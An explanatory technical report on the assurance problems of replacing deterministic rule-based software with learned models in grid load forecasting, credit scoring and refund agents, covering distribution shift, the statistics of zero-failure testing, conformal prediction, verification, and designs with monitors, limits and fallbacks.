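# Replacing deterministic software with learned models in power grids, finance and customer service: reliability, assurance and fallbacks

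## Rule-based software and learned models in grids, banks and customer service

Power grids, banks and customer-service desks have long relied on software that follows rules or formulas people wrote, such as "refuse a refund more than 30 days after delivery". Such a program is a deterministic code path, which gives the same output for the same input and which an auditor can check line by line. Utilities, lenders and retailers now hand some of these decisions to learned models, which are programs whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. The term covers plain regressions as well as ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and the large language models behind chatbots.

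Replacing rule-based software with learned models affects how people can know that a system works. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is reliable enough for its use. It has traditionally started from a specification of what the software must do, which engineers check the code against. A learned model's individual parameters have no such specification. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that established safeguards and validation techniques for software are therefore generally incompatible with machine learning. Engineers respond by putting other components around the model. A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs during use and determines whether the system may act on them. A fallback takes over when the model is unreliable, and may be a simpler model, a fixed rule, a safe state or a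 person.

### From input to consequence

A load forecast predicts electricity demand. Each day the organisations that balance supply and demand on the US grid forecast demand for every hour of the next day to plan which power plants will run, according to Today in Energy, a bulletin of the US energy statistics agency. Temperature, humidity, cloud, wind and the day of the week matter most in short-term forecasts. A forecast that is too high can keep unnecessary plants on standby, and one that is too low can leave the grid short of reserve in an emergency, according to *Load Forecasting*, an explainer from PJM, the grid operator that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

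A rule-based load forecaster might start from a past day with similar weather, correct it for temperature with a fixed formula, and apply written exceptions. *The Application of Rule-based Knowledge to Load Forecasting of Electrical Power Systems*, a Durham University thesis, describes a statistical model for normal days and written exceptions for British public holidays, with different methods for an ordinary bank-holiday Monday and the Christmas period. Chen, Luh and colleagues (2010), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting*, kept the step of choosing a similar day but fed that day's load into a neural network. A fully learned model has no written rule for Christmas. It takes in weather, calendar and recent demand and returns 24 hourly figures, and the accuracy of its Christmas forecast is limited by the few Christmases in its data.

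The operator must also hold spare capacity in case the forecast is wrong. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, sets one fast-acting reserve by formula in its draft method for 2026 (ERCOT, 2025). The formula takes errors in forecasting net load (demand minus wind and solar output) from the same month of the previous two years and uses their 95th percentile, the level that only one error in twenty exceeded. California's grid operator, CAISO, sets its day-ahead reserve with quantile regression, according to its explanation published by ESIG (2024), an industry group for grid engineers. This technique fits a chosen percentile instead of an average. CAISO uses it to estimate the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of forecast error for each hour, which become the upward and downward requirements. The Texas formula is a written rule whose result depends entirely on data, so a single system can combine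 features of rule-based software and learned models.

A lender's code might decline anyone who missed a payment in the past year or whose debt repayments exceed 40% of income. A clerk can tell a rejected applicant exactly which test they failed. If the lender replaces these tests with a tree ensemble fitted to past loans, the model estimates each applicant's chance of default, say 4.1%, and a single remaining rule approves everyone below 5%. The lender bears the loss when the estimate is too low. When it is too high, a creditworthy applicant goes without the loan, and this error leaves little trace because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) point out in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that people whom the previous model rejected are missing from the data for the next one, a problem that credit analysts call reject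 inference.

In a rule-based refund system, the customer fills in a form with the order number, the delivery date and a reason chosen from a menu. The code checks whether the date falls within the returns window and pays or refuses the refund. With a language model, the customer can instead write "the lamp came cracked and it was a present" and attach a photograph. An agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools such as databases and payment systems, looks up the order, applies the returns policy and issues the refund. If the agent misreads the policy, it pays a refund the retailer does not owe or refuses one the customer is due.

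### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People often contrast deterministic code with "probabilistic" AI, but "probabilistic" can mean either that an output is an estimate that carries error, like a 70% chance of rain, or that the output varies between identical runs. The default model above is probabilistic only in the first sense, because the same application yields 4.1% every time. A refund agent may be probabilistic in both senses, because engineers usually build randomness into the output of language models, as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote this guidance with counterparts in six other countries.

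A trained neural network with fixed weights is a long calculation. On the same machine with the same settings, it can give the same answer to the same input indefinitely, but that answer may be wrong every time. Engineers also can't be sure how it will respond to an input that nobody has tried. Training adjusts millions or billions of parameters to reduce errors on the training data. The National Academies committee observes that this rarely eliminates those errors, and that even eliminating them would guarantee nothing about new cases. Statistical bounds exist, but they depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice. Engineers can't find the gaps by reading the weights either. The committee gives the example of an image network that correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, then labels it an ostrich after a change too slight for the eye to notice.

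Written code can be just as consistently wrong. For 2026, ERCOT adopted a new method of setting two of its slower reserves. A program simulates many combinations of forecast error and plant breakdown and adjusts the reserve until the chance of falling below a set threshold is one in ten years (Mago, 2025, *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*). ERCOT calls the model probabilistic, in the first of the two senses, but its output is a fixed table with one figure for each hour of the day in each month. In July 2026, ERCOT announced that the figures were too low (ERCOT, 2026, *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology*). Errors in processing and aligning the forecast-error data, and faults in the optimisation, had caused the model to understate the uncertainty. A corrected model would have required about 3,700 megawatts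 more in each hour, on average.

That is a large error. The independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, had put the average purchase under Mago's proposal at about 5,100 megawatts, and had argued that about 2,000 of those added nothing to reliability. Running the program again would have produced much the same low table, so it could not have exposed the fault. ERCOT reported no reliability problems in the meantime, which it attributed to spare capacity on the system, part of it from new batteries. It then asked the Texas regulator to let it keep the posted quantities for the rest of the year, with increases in a limited number of mostly overnight hours, according to its *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements Update* (2026).

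### When conditions depart from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it formally as a difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between training and use, where x is the inputs and y is the outcome. Since P(x, y) equals both P(y|x) × P(x) and P(x|y) × P(y), the change can occur in any of these factors, and researchers distinguish three main forms.

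| Form of shift | Power grid | Lending | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift): P(x) moves, P(y\|x) stays | A summer brings hotter days than the records contain, while demand still follows temperature in the same way | A lender starts accepting students, who repay as their incomes and histories would predict | A shop adds furniture to its range, and customers describe kinds of damage that were rare before |
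| Changed outcome frequencies (label or prior probability shift): P(y) moves, P(x\|y) stays | Ageing transformers fail more often, with the same warning signs as before | Defaults double, and the new defaulters' files resemble those of earlier ones | False claims grow from 2% to 10% of requests, in the same wording |
| Changed relation (concept shift): P(y\|x) moves | In a pandemic, the same weather and weekday go with lower demand | In a recession, the same income and history carry more risk | The shop shortens its returns window, so the same request has a different right answer |

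Published definitions vary more than the table shows. Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply the category of changed outcome frequencies only to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. By that definition the lending example in the middle row would not count, because an applicant's circumstances lead to default, not the reverse. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, drops the restriction. For credit scoring, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) lists changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and outcomes as the forms to expect, and says the changed relation commonly results from a sudden change in the economy or loan policy.

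A change in frequencies alone can do damage. Suppose a model flags 90% of false refund claims and, by mistake, 5% of honest ones. When 2% of all claims are false, about 27% of the flagged claims are false. When 10% of all claims are false, about 67% of the flagged claims are. A threshold that suited the old mix of claims no longer suits the new one, even though the model is the same and false claims look the same.

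Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider a changed relation the hardest of the three to handle. One reason, visible in the table, is that the inputs can look ordinary. During a lockdown, for example, a monitor that compares today's weather with past weather will detect nothing unusual. The error shows only when outcomes are known, which takes a day for a load forecast and can take years for a loan. In 2012, they considered the problem impossible to solve when the inputs and the relation change together.

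Distribution shift can also come from inside the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists faults in surrounding equipment among its causes, including a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. With that fault, a load forecaster would process a hot afternoon of 30°C as 30°F, which is below freezing.

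Engineers try to limit these risks by stating an operating range, the set of conditions for which they have tested and approved a model. Hodge and colleagues, who call this range the operational design domain, use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to show that a model can also fail inside it. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside the range, but it may also fail on a rare European sign because the training images contained too few examples, or on another European sign because of the way its developers tuned the training. A load forecaster approved for temperatures between −10 and 38 degrees can have similar gaps within that range, for instance on a mild Christmas Day.

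Deterministic code is also vulnerable to changed conditions. For example, a percentile of the last two years' errors will lag if a region suddenly adds a lot of solar power, but anyone who reads the formula can see that it will lag and why.

### Advising, deciding within limits and acting alone

How much an error matters depends on what the organisation lets the model do with its output. PJM aims to keep its short-term forecasts within 3% of actual use. At its summer peak of roughly 154,000 megawatts, a forecast could meet that target and still be about 4,600 megawatts too low.

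If the model advises, an operator sees the figure beside other forecasts and the weather report, and can schedule more plants. If the model decides within limits, software schedules plants from the forecast, but only if the forecast is within a set distance of a simple check, such as a similar-day estimate, and it never lets reserves drop below a fixed minimum. The error may still get through, but its largest possible effect is known in advance. If the model acts alone, the low figure goes directly into the schedule. Some plants need hours to start, so by the time demand exceeds the schedule, the operator may have only expensive options left.

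CISA makes a related distinction between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a utility's ordinary process for approving changes, and active systems, which directly influence control. It warns that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice them. Human oversight has limits too, because operators who rely heavily on a model can lose the skill to run equipment without it and can miss whatever the model missed.

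California's reserve is an example of such a limit, with people choosing the percentile and a regression calculating the megawatts. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026) records that the operator chose the 90th percentile instead of the 97.5th for the product's 2026 launch, which cut the requirement significantly in every area. The department wanted the operator to be ready to lower the percentile further if reserve prices were too high. People there set how cautious all the hourly figures should be, instead of reviewing each one as an adviser's client would. A bank does something similar when it lets a model approve loans up to a fixed sum, as does a retailer when it lets an agent pay refunds below a set amount and passes the rest to staff.

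### Where the models sit in a utility

Utilities separate their office computers from their operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as substations and pumps. Engineers commonly describe this separation with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from devices connected to the physical process up to the business network. CISA's guidance places examples of AI within this hierarchy.

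| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems for one process or line | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
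| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems and data archives for a whole site | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of exported operational data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The agencies' table of where such models fit mixes established and potential uses, so it does not show what utilities have installed. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. A model at a lower level does not necessarily have more control. At level 2 it may only raise an alarm, but at level 1 it can be part of the controller that regulates the equipment, where a person may have little time to step in.

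### Why organisations adopt them

Accuracy is one reason to replace rule-based software with learned models. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, deep learning cut the error rate from 26% to below 3%, according to the National Academies. Load forecasts depend on weather prediction, where AI models now match or exceed conventional physics-based models on many measures. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, also expects these models to give utilities faster and more frequent inputs, according to its *Load Forecasting Initiative*. Speed matters to PJM, which already uses machine learning for short-term forecasting, because it needs a demand figure for every five minutes of the next six hours.

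The other major attraction of learned models is that they can handle input that rules cannot. No practical list of conditions covers every way a customer might describe a cracked lamp, or every way a corroded insulator might look in a drone photograph. The National Academies committee notes that rule-based systems also adapt poorly to situations their writers did not foresee. A learned model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down.

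These gains are averages over familiar conditions. EPRI says modern load-forecasting methods are accurate overall but can perform poorly in extreme events such as severe winter storms, when power shortages do the most harm. The National Academies committee gives a starker example from drone racing, where a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after a small change to the track. The committee also compares the 5% error rate considered excellent on ImageNet with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that standards call for in safety-critical software. Errors per photograph and subsystem failures are different measures, but the gap is so large that the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it.

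CISA advises utilities to check first whether an established tool already does the job. In its worked example, a hypothetical generator owner wants 30 days' warning of failures. The owner writes down the requirements, including that false alarms be rare, before choosing a model, and defines success as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs.

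## Theory: what tests can show about rare failures and changed conditions

A mathematical result about testing holds for every model that meets its assumptions, so a utility can work out before testing how much a test record with no failures would prove. The mathematics can't show whether the assumptions hold for a particular grid or loan book. The two assumptions that cause most of the problems with learned models are that test cases are independent of one another and that they resemble the cases the model will handle in use.

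### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error (5% here). For a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is approximately 3/n. Carter and Woolson warn doctors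 running small drug trials not to conclude that a treatment is harmless just because nobody in the sample was harmed.

Suppose a utility has ten years of daily load forecasts, about 3,650 in all, and none missed demand badly enough to threaten supply. The upper limit on the rate of serious misses is then 3/3,650 per day, or one in 3.3 years. A forecaster that failed that often would still have one chance in twenty of going ten years without a serious miss. For equipment that runs continuously, the same rule works with hours in place of trials.

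| Claim, at 95% confidence | Record without failures that it requires |
|---|---|
| A refund agent mishandles fewer than 1 request in 1,000 | 3,000 requests |
| A load forecaster has a serious miss less than once in ten years | 30 years of daily forecasts |
| A controller fails fewer than 10⁻⁵ times per hour (once in 11 years) | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| A controller fails fewer than 10⁻⁹ times per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

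The rule is useful to the retailer, which can run 3,000 test conversations quickly and cheaply. But a desk that handles 10,000 requests a day could pass that test and still make up to ten mistakes daily. A manufacturer could test the grid controller by running 100 copies for 3,000 hours each, which would take about four months. That works only if the copies face independent conditions, because a hundred controllers that go through the same mild winter in one region mostly repeat one test.

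Daily forecasts have the same weakness. A storm that lasts five days is closer to one trial than to five, so ten years of forecasts contain fewer than 3,650 independent trials. A lender may have a million repaid loans but only one recession in its data, so n is close to one when testing how its model behaves in recessions.

The 3/n figure is a limit, but people sometimes misuse it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious figures can distort later calculations. For example, a utility comparing a new model tested for 100 days with an old formula used for ten years would get a limit 36 times higher for the new model, only because its record is shorter. They recommend stating openly what is already known about the failure rate and combining it with the data.

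### Failures too rare for testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to software such as flight control. Their example was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

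Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing bugs one at a time and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm that the versions fail independently. If they did, and each of three versions failed once in a million runs, two or more would fail together in only about 3 runs in a trillion. Suppose instead that each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and two fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a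 tester who then assumed independence would put the joint rate near 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs even when the teams that wrote them never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same applies to a learned model and its fallback, which are in effect two versions of one program. An unprecedented ice storm can cause both a neural load forecaster and its fallback, a similar-day rule, to fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which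 one cause disables both a component and its backup.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives ten inputs per second and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target is 1.14 million years. If it receives one input a day, as a day-ahead load forecaster does, the figure falls to 1.3 years. They doubt that the exception helps much, partly because the tester must also determine whether each answer is right. A utility can compare forecasts with the actual load for only 365 days a year. It would have to simulate the other test days, and the test would depend on how realistic the simulated storms are.

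Littlewood and Strigini, who worked at City University in London, reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian probability, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them with data. For an observer who begins in complete ignorance, the chance that a program survives a further period t after running without failure for a period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after ten years without a failure, the chance of ten more is 50%. To give a system a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure after testing it for only a thousand, an observer must have more or less believed in those odds before the test began.

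Their analysis also applies to retraining. A repair to a program can introduce a new fault, so testers need a fresh run without failures before they can trust the repaired version as much as the old one. Refitting a neural network can change every weight, so a utility that refits its forecaster every month can't simply add up the failure-free months as though they came from a single model. Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no method for using its record in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

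*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, complains that readers wrongly took the earlier work to set 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ as the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts remained about the simulator and the program that checks the results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

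Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respected rejected probabilities for design faults altogether and wanted better engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between practices requires some idea of how often systems approved under each one will fail. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) reports that when expensive analyses predict that accidents will be very rare, they are often wrong.

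These limits matter most for fast controllers and rare emergencies. A retailer can tolerate an error rate of one in a thousand, and it can test for that rate.

### Reading and proving code

Engineers can check ordinary software by reading the code and by proof, as well as by testing. A reviewer who reads the line "refuse if more than 30 days have passed since delivery" learns what the program will do for every date, including those that no tester tried. For more complicated code, an engineer can use a proof tool to check that the program meets its written specification on all possible inputs. Littlewood and Strigini described such work as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults. Such evidence can support much stronger claims than a few thousand tests can. Littlewood and Strigini also regretted that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved"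 property later turned out to be false.

A load forecaster has no comparable chance of being perfect. If it predicts 9,000 megawatts and demand turns out to be 9,050, it has made an ordinary error that no reviewer could have removed. The utility needs to know how often the errors are large, which is again a statistical question. A proof can show that the software does the network's arithmetic correctly, but badly fitted weights will still produce a bad forecast. As noted earlier, engineers cannot find such faults by reading the weights.

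### A bound on error under distribution shift

If the test cases differ from the cases in use, 3/n no longer applies. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how much a model's error can grow when it moves from one population to another. Their bound covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an applicant will default. With probability at least 1 − δ,

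error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½D + 4√[(2v × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

Suppose a lender fitted its model to employed applicants and now wants to use it for students.

| Term | Meaning | Can the lender know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error on old cases | How often the model is wrong about employed applicants | Yes, from repaid and defaulted loans |
| ½D | Take any two models of the same type and compare how often they disagree about students and about employed applicants; this is the largest such gap, estimated from samples | In principle, from application forms alone |
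| Square-root term | Allowance for estimating D from only m applications per group; v (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the type of model is | Yes, if the lender knows v |
| λ | For the single model of this type that does best on both groups together, its error on one plus its error on the other | Not until enough student loans have run their course |

The lender can gauge D by training a second model to tell students' applications from the others. If even the best such model does little better than chance, D is small, and this type of model can detect little difference between the new applicants and the old ones.

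The bound rarely gives a useful number. For a linear scorecard with nine inputs, which has a v of 10, the square-root term alone is 0.57 with 10,000 applications from each group and δ at 5%. The lender would learn only that the error rate on students is below some figure greater than 57%, and a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. The lender would need about two million applications from each group to reduce that term to 0.05. For a model with a v of 1,000, the term is still close to 2 with 100,000 applications per group, which places no limit on the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

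More data would not solve the problem with λ. If a recession changes the relation between applications and defaults but not the applications themselves, D stays near zero. The change appears only in λ, which the lender can't measure without outcomes from the recession. Ben-David and colleagues say that an absolute bound would require strong assumptions about how the old and new populations are related, which they preferred to avoid by accepting a bound relative to λ.

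The theory is more useful for deciding how to weight a few labelled new cases against many old ones. In a test on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate weights gave better results than using only one source or weighting all cases equally.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It leaves the model alone and puts an interval around each prediction, wide enough to contain the true value a chosen share of the time. That share is the interval's coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the common "split" version. For a load forecaster and a coverage of 90%, it could work like this:

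1. The engineer sets aside 19 past days that played no part in fitting the model.
2. For each of these days, the engineer calculates the gap between forecast and actual demand, ignoring its direction. Sorted, the gaps are 20, 30, 50, 60, 80, 90, 110, 120, 140, 150, 170, 190, 210, 240, 270, 300, 340, 400 and 650 megawatts.
3. Ninety percent of 19 is 17.1, which rounds up to 18, so the engineer takes the 18th-smallest gap, 400 megawatts.
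4. The model forecasts 9,000 megawatts for tomorrow. The interval runs from 8,600 to 9,400.

If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the other 19, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 18, and so does not exceed 400 megawatts, is 18/20, or 90%. In general, with n set-aside days and a target miss rate of α, the coverage is n(1 − α), rounded up, divided by n + 1.

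This argument holds for any model and any distribution of errors. A bad model gets wide intervals, but their coverage is still right. The method also works on models that predict percentiles, such as the quantile regression behind California's reserve. For these models, the engineer measures how far each actual value fell outside the predicted range.

The argument holds only if the days are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them, tomorrow included, would not change the probabilities. Days of electricity demand are not exchangeable, because summers differ from winters, demand grows, and storms last for days. If the 19 days came from a mild spring and tomorrow brings a heat wave, tomorrow's gap is likely to be among the largest, and the 90% probability no longer holds. ERCOT's reserve formula depends on a similar assumption and has no formal guarantee.

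Even when days are exchangeable, the guarantee is an average over all kinds of day. If one day in 20 is stormy, a method could cover 94.7% of calm days and no stormy ones and still have 90% coverage overall. The interval also doesn't indicate how large the misses will be. In the example, it would have missed the 650-megawatt day by 250 megawatts.

### Correct coverage and a bad week

Gibbs and Candès dropped the assumption of exchangeable days by adjusting the interval after each outcome. Let α be the target miss rate and aₜ the working miss rate that sets the width of the interval on day t. After each day, the engineer updates it:

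aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if demand fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A miss then lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the working rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and always contains demand.

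They proved that, over T days, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{a₁, 1 − a₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, however the distribution shifts. With the paper's settings and a starting rate of 0.1, it keeps the miss rate within 181/T of the target after T forecasts. For a daily forecaster, that margin is about 50 percentage points after one year, which is almost no guarantee. It would take 18,100 days, or about 50 years, to shrink to one point. This is the worst case, and typical results should be much better.

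The long-run average can also hide the failure that a grid operator fears. A 90% interval may miss on about 36 days a year. If seven of those misses fall in a single storm week and the other 29 are spread over the rest of the year, the annual coverage is right, but the operator is short of reserve every day of the storm. The updates react too slowly to prevent this. Seven misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.1 to 0.0685, so the next interval uses roughly the 93rd percentile of past gaps instead of the 90th. With the 19 gaps above, both percentiles are the 18th-smallest gap, so the interval does not widen. It would take 23 misses in a row to make the interval infinite.

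A larger step makes the interval adjust faster, but with γ = 0.05, three misses in a row are enough to make it infinite, and no operator can buy infinite reserve. Infinite intervals also count as hits, so a method that gave an infinite interval on nine days and an empty one on the tenth would achieve 90% coverage while giving the operator no information.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock-market volatility. They examined 12 stocks and displayed four on which intervals with a fixed rate had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed close to 90% throughout. However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A method can miss on 50 of those days and still reach 90%, so this measure can't show whether it missed every day of a bad week.

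Another group kept the simple method and calculated how much coverage it loses. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber and colleagues give each past day a weight fixed in advance, for instance a high one for recent days. Their guarantee, as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates it, is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ

Each wᵢ is the weight of day i, scaled so that the weights add up to less than 1. Each dᵢ measures how much the probabilities would change if day i and tomorrow swapped places, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). If the weighted sum of the dᵢ is 0.05, a 90% interval is still guaranteed at least 85% coverage. If the days are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights don't lower the guaranteed coverage.

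Nobody knows the dᵢ. They are total variation distances, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples from arbitrary distributions can't give accurate estimates of this kind of distance. An engineer can use experience to choose sensible weights for a normal summer. But before a storm unlike any on record, every past day may be far from tomorrow, in which case no choice of weights will make the guarantee useful.

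Later work has refined both approaches without removing this limit. Several successors to the adaptive method combine or adjust step sizes, so the engineer need not choose one. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) still describes average coverage over the stream of data as the weaker guarantee available when shifts may be large, sudden and unknown. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) concerns guarantees at a moment chosen based on the data, such as the day when a utility decides that its forecaster has done well enough to act alone. It describes a method by Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026) that uses more cautious percentiles at each step. But the engineer must set the interval before the outcome is known, so if conditions change abruptly that day, the interval can miss the outcome with a probability close to one.

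### Formal verification and deliberate sampling

Engineers can deliberately collect data on rare conditions instead of waiting for them to turn up. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, agrees that learning theory gives guarantees only for cases from the same distribution as the training data, and that error can be arbitrarily large where those data are thin. Dietterich therefore proposes dividing the operating range into scenarios and collecting data for each, with more where the risk is greater.

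The 3/n rule shows how much this can help. Suppose severe ice storms come once in five years. Ten years of records contain about two, too few to say much about how reliable a forecaster is in them. If the utility tests its forecaster on 300 independent simulated ice storms and sees no serious miss, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of serious misses is below 1% per storm. At one storm in five years, that is less than one serious miss in 500 years on average. The calculation depends on the simulated storms resembling real ones and on the utility knowing how often real ones come. It also covers only the scenarios somebody thought to list, and a utility that had listed every kind of weather before 2020 could still have left out a pandemic.

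Dietterich also proposes a check on how a model behaves between its training examples. If a forecaster gives 9,000 megawatts for a day at 30°C and 10,000 for a similar day at 34°C, its forecast for 32°C should be near 9,500. For neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂, the engineer looks for the largest difference between f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) and αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂) as α runs from 0 (at x₂) to 1 (at x₁). A small difference rules out wild swings between the examples, but it can't show that the straight line is correct or how the model behaves on days hotter than any in the data. Dietterich cautions that the methods for calculating this difference may not scale to large models.

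This check is a form of formal verification, in which a program proves that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a defined set. A utility might want proof that a temperature change of half a degree never moves the forecast by more than 2%, and a lender that a higher income, with everything else equal, never raises an applicant's estimated risk. Such properties suit forecasting and credit models because these often have fairly few inputs, with clear meanings. Researchers have also verified small networks that approximate the flow of power through a grid.

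The main obstacle to verifying networks is their size. The National Academies committee reports that, at a 2023 competition for verification tools, even the leading method worked on small sets of simple images, orders of magnitude short of the scale of the computer vision networks then in use. Many tools split a problem into cases, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of splits. The proofs are also limited in scope, since most concern small changes to an image's pixels, and a change in the weather has no such simple description. Some researchers train a second model to generate realistic variations and then verify the network against those, so the proof is only as good as the second model.

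Verification also doesn't protect against a change in the relation between a model's inputs and what it predicts. During a lockdown, a forecasting model could respond to temperature exactly as its proof guarantees and still overestimate demand every day.

The committee considers it infeasible to scale existing verification methods far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for language models. Listing scenarios is also harder because, as Dietterich notes, general-purpose AI has no defined operating range outside narrow applications. A retailer therefore can't prove that its refund agent will read every complaint correctly, but it can prove that the payment code rejects any refund above $100, whatever the agent requests.

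## Design analysis: monitors, limits and fallbacks around a learned model

An organisation can replace a deterministic code path with a learned model and a smaller amount of written code. The written code may make the final decision, limit what the model can do, take over from it, pass cases to staff, or carry out actions a language model proposes. These five arrangements differ in which parts engineers must verify and which errors can still get through.

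| Arrangement | Control flow | What engineers must verify | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model advises, old code decides | The old code makes the decision, and the model's output goes to a screen or a log | The old code, and that the model can't change its result | The old code keeps its own errors; staff may override it to follow a wrong model |
| Model decides within hard limits | The model proposes a value, and written code rejects it or cuts it to the nearest allowed value | The limits, and that no output can bypass them | Errors inside the limits; limits that block a correct but unusual answer |
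| Monitor switches to a simpler controller | The model acts until a monitor detects trouble, then a verified program takes over | The monitor, the simpler program and the switch | Missed or late alarms; a backup that fails for the same reason as the model |
| Model abstains, person decides | The model handles cases where its confidence is high enough, and staff take the rest | The confidence figures, and the accuracy and capacity of staff | Confident errors; long queues and hurried decisions |
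| Language model interprets, code enforces | The language model turns a request into a proposed action, which written code checks and executes | The policy code, the records it reads, and that the model has no other way to act | A permitted action that rests on a misread request; policies that are hard to write as code |

Design analysis means tracing a model's wrong output through the system on paper to see whether a monitor, limit or fallback would stop it. This can reveal unguarded paths before they cause an accident, but it can't establish failure rates, so the rates in the worked examples below are assumptions.

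### Advice and hard limits

If the model only advises, a wrong output changes nothing unless a person acts on it. The organisation also gains little, because the old code still makes the decisions. This arrangement is most useful as a trial, as in shadow running, where engineers feed live inputs to the model and record its outputs without using them.

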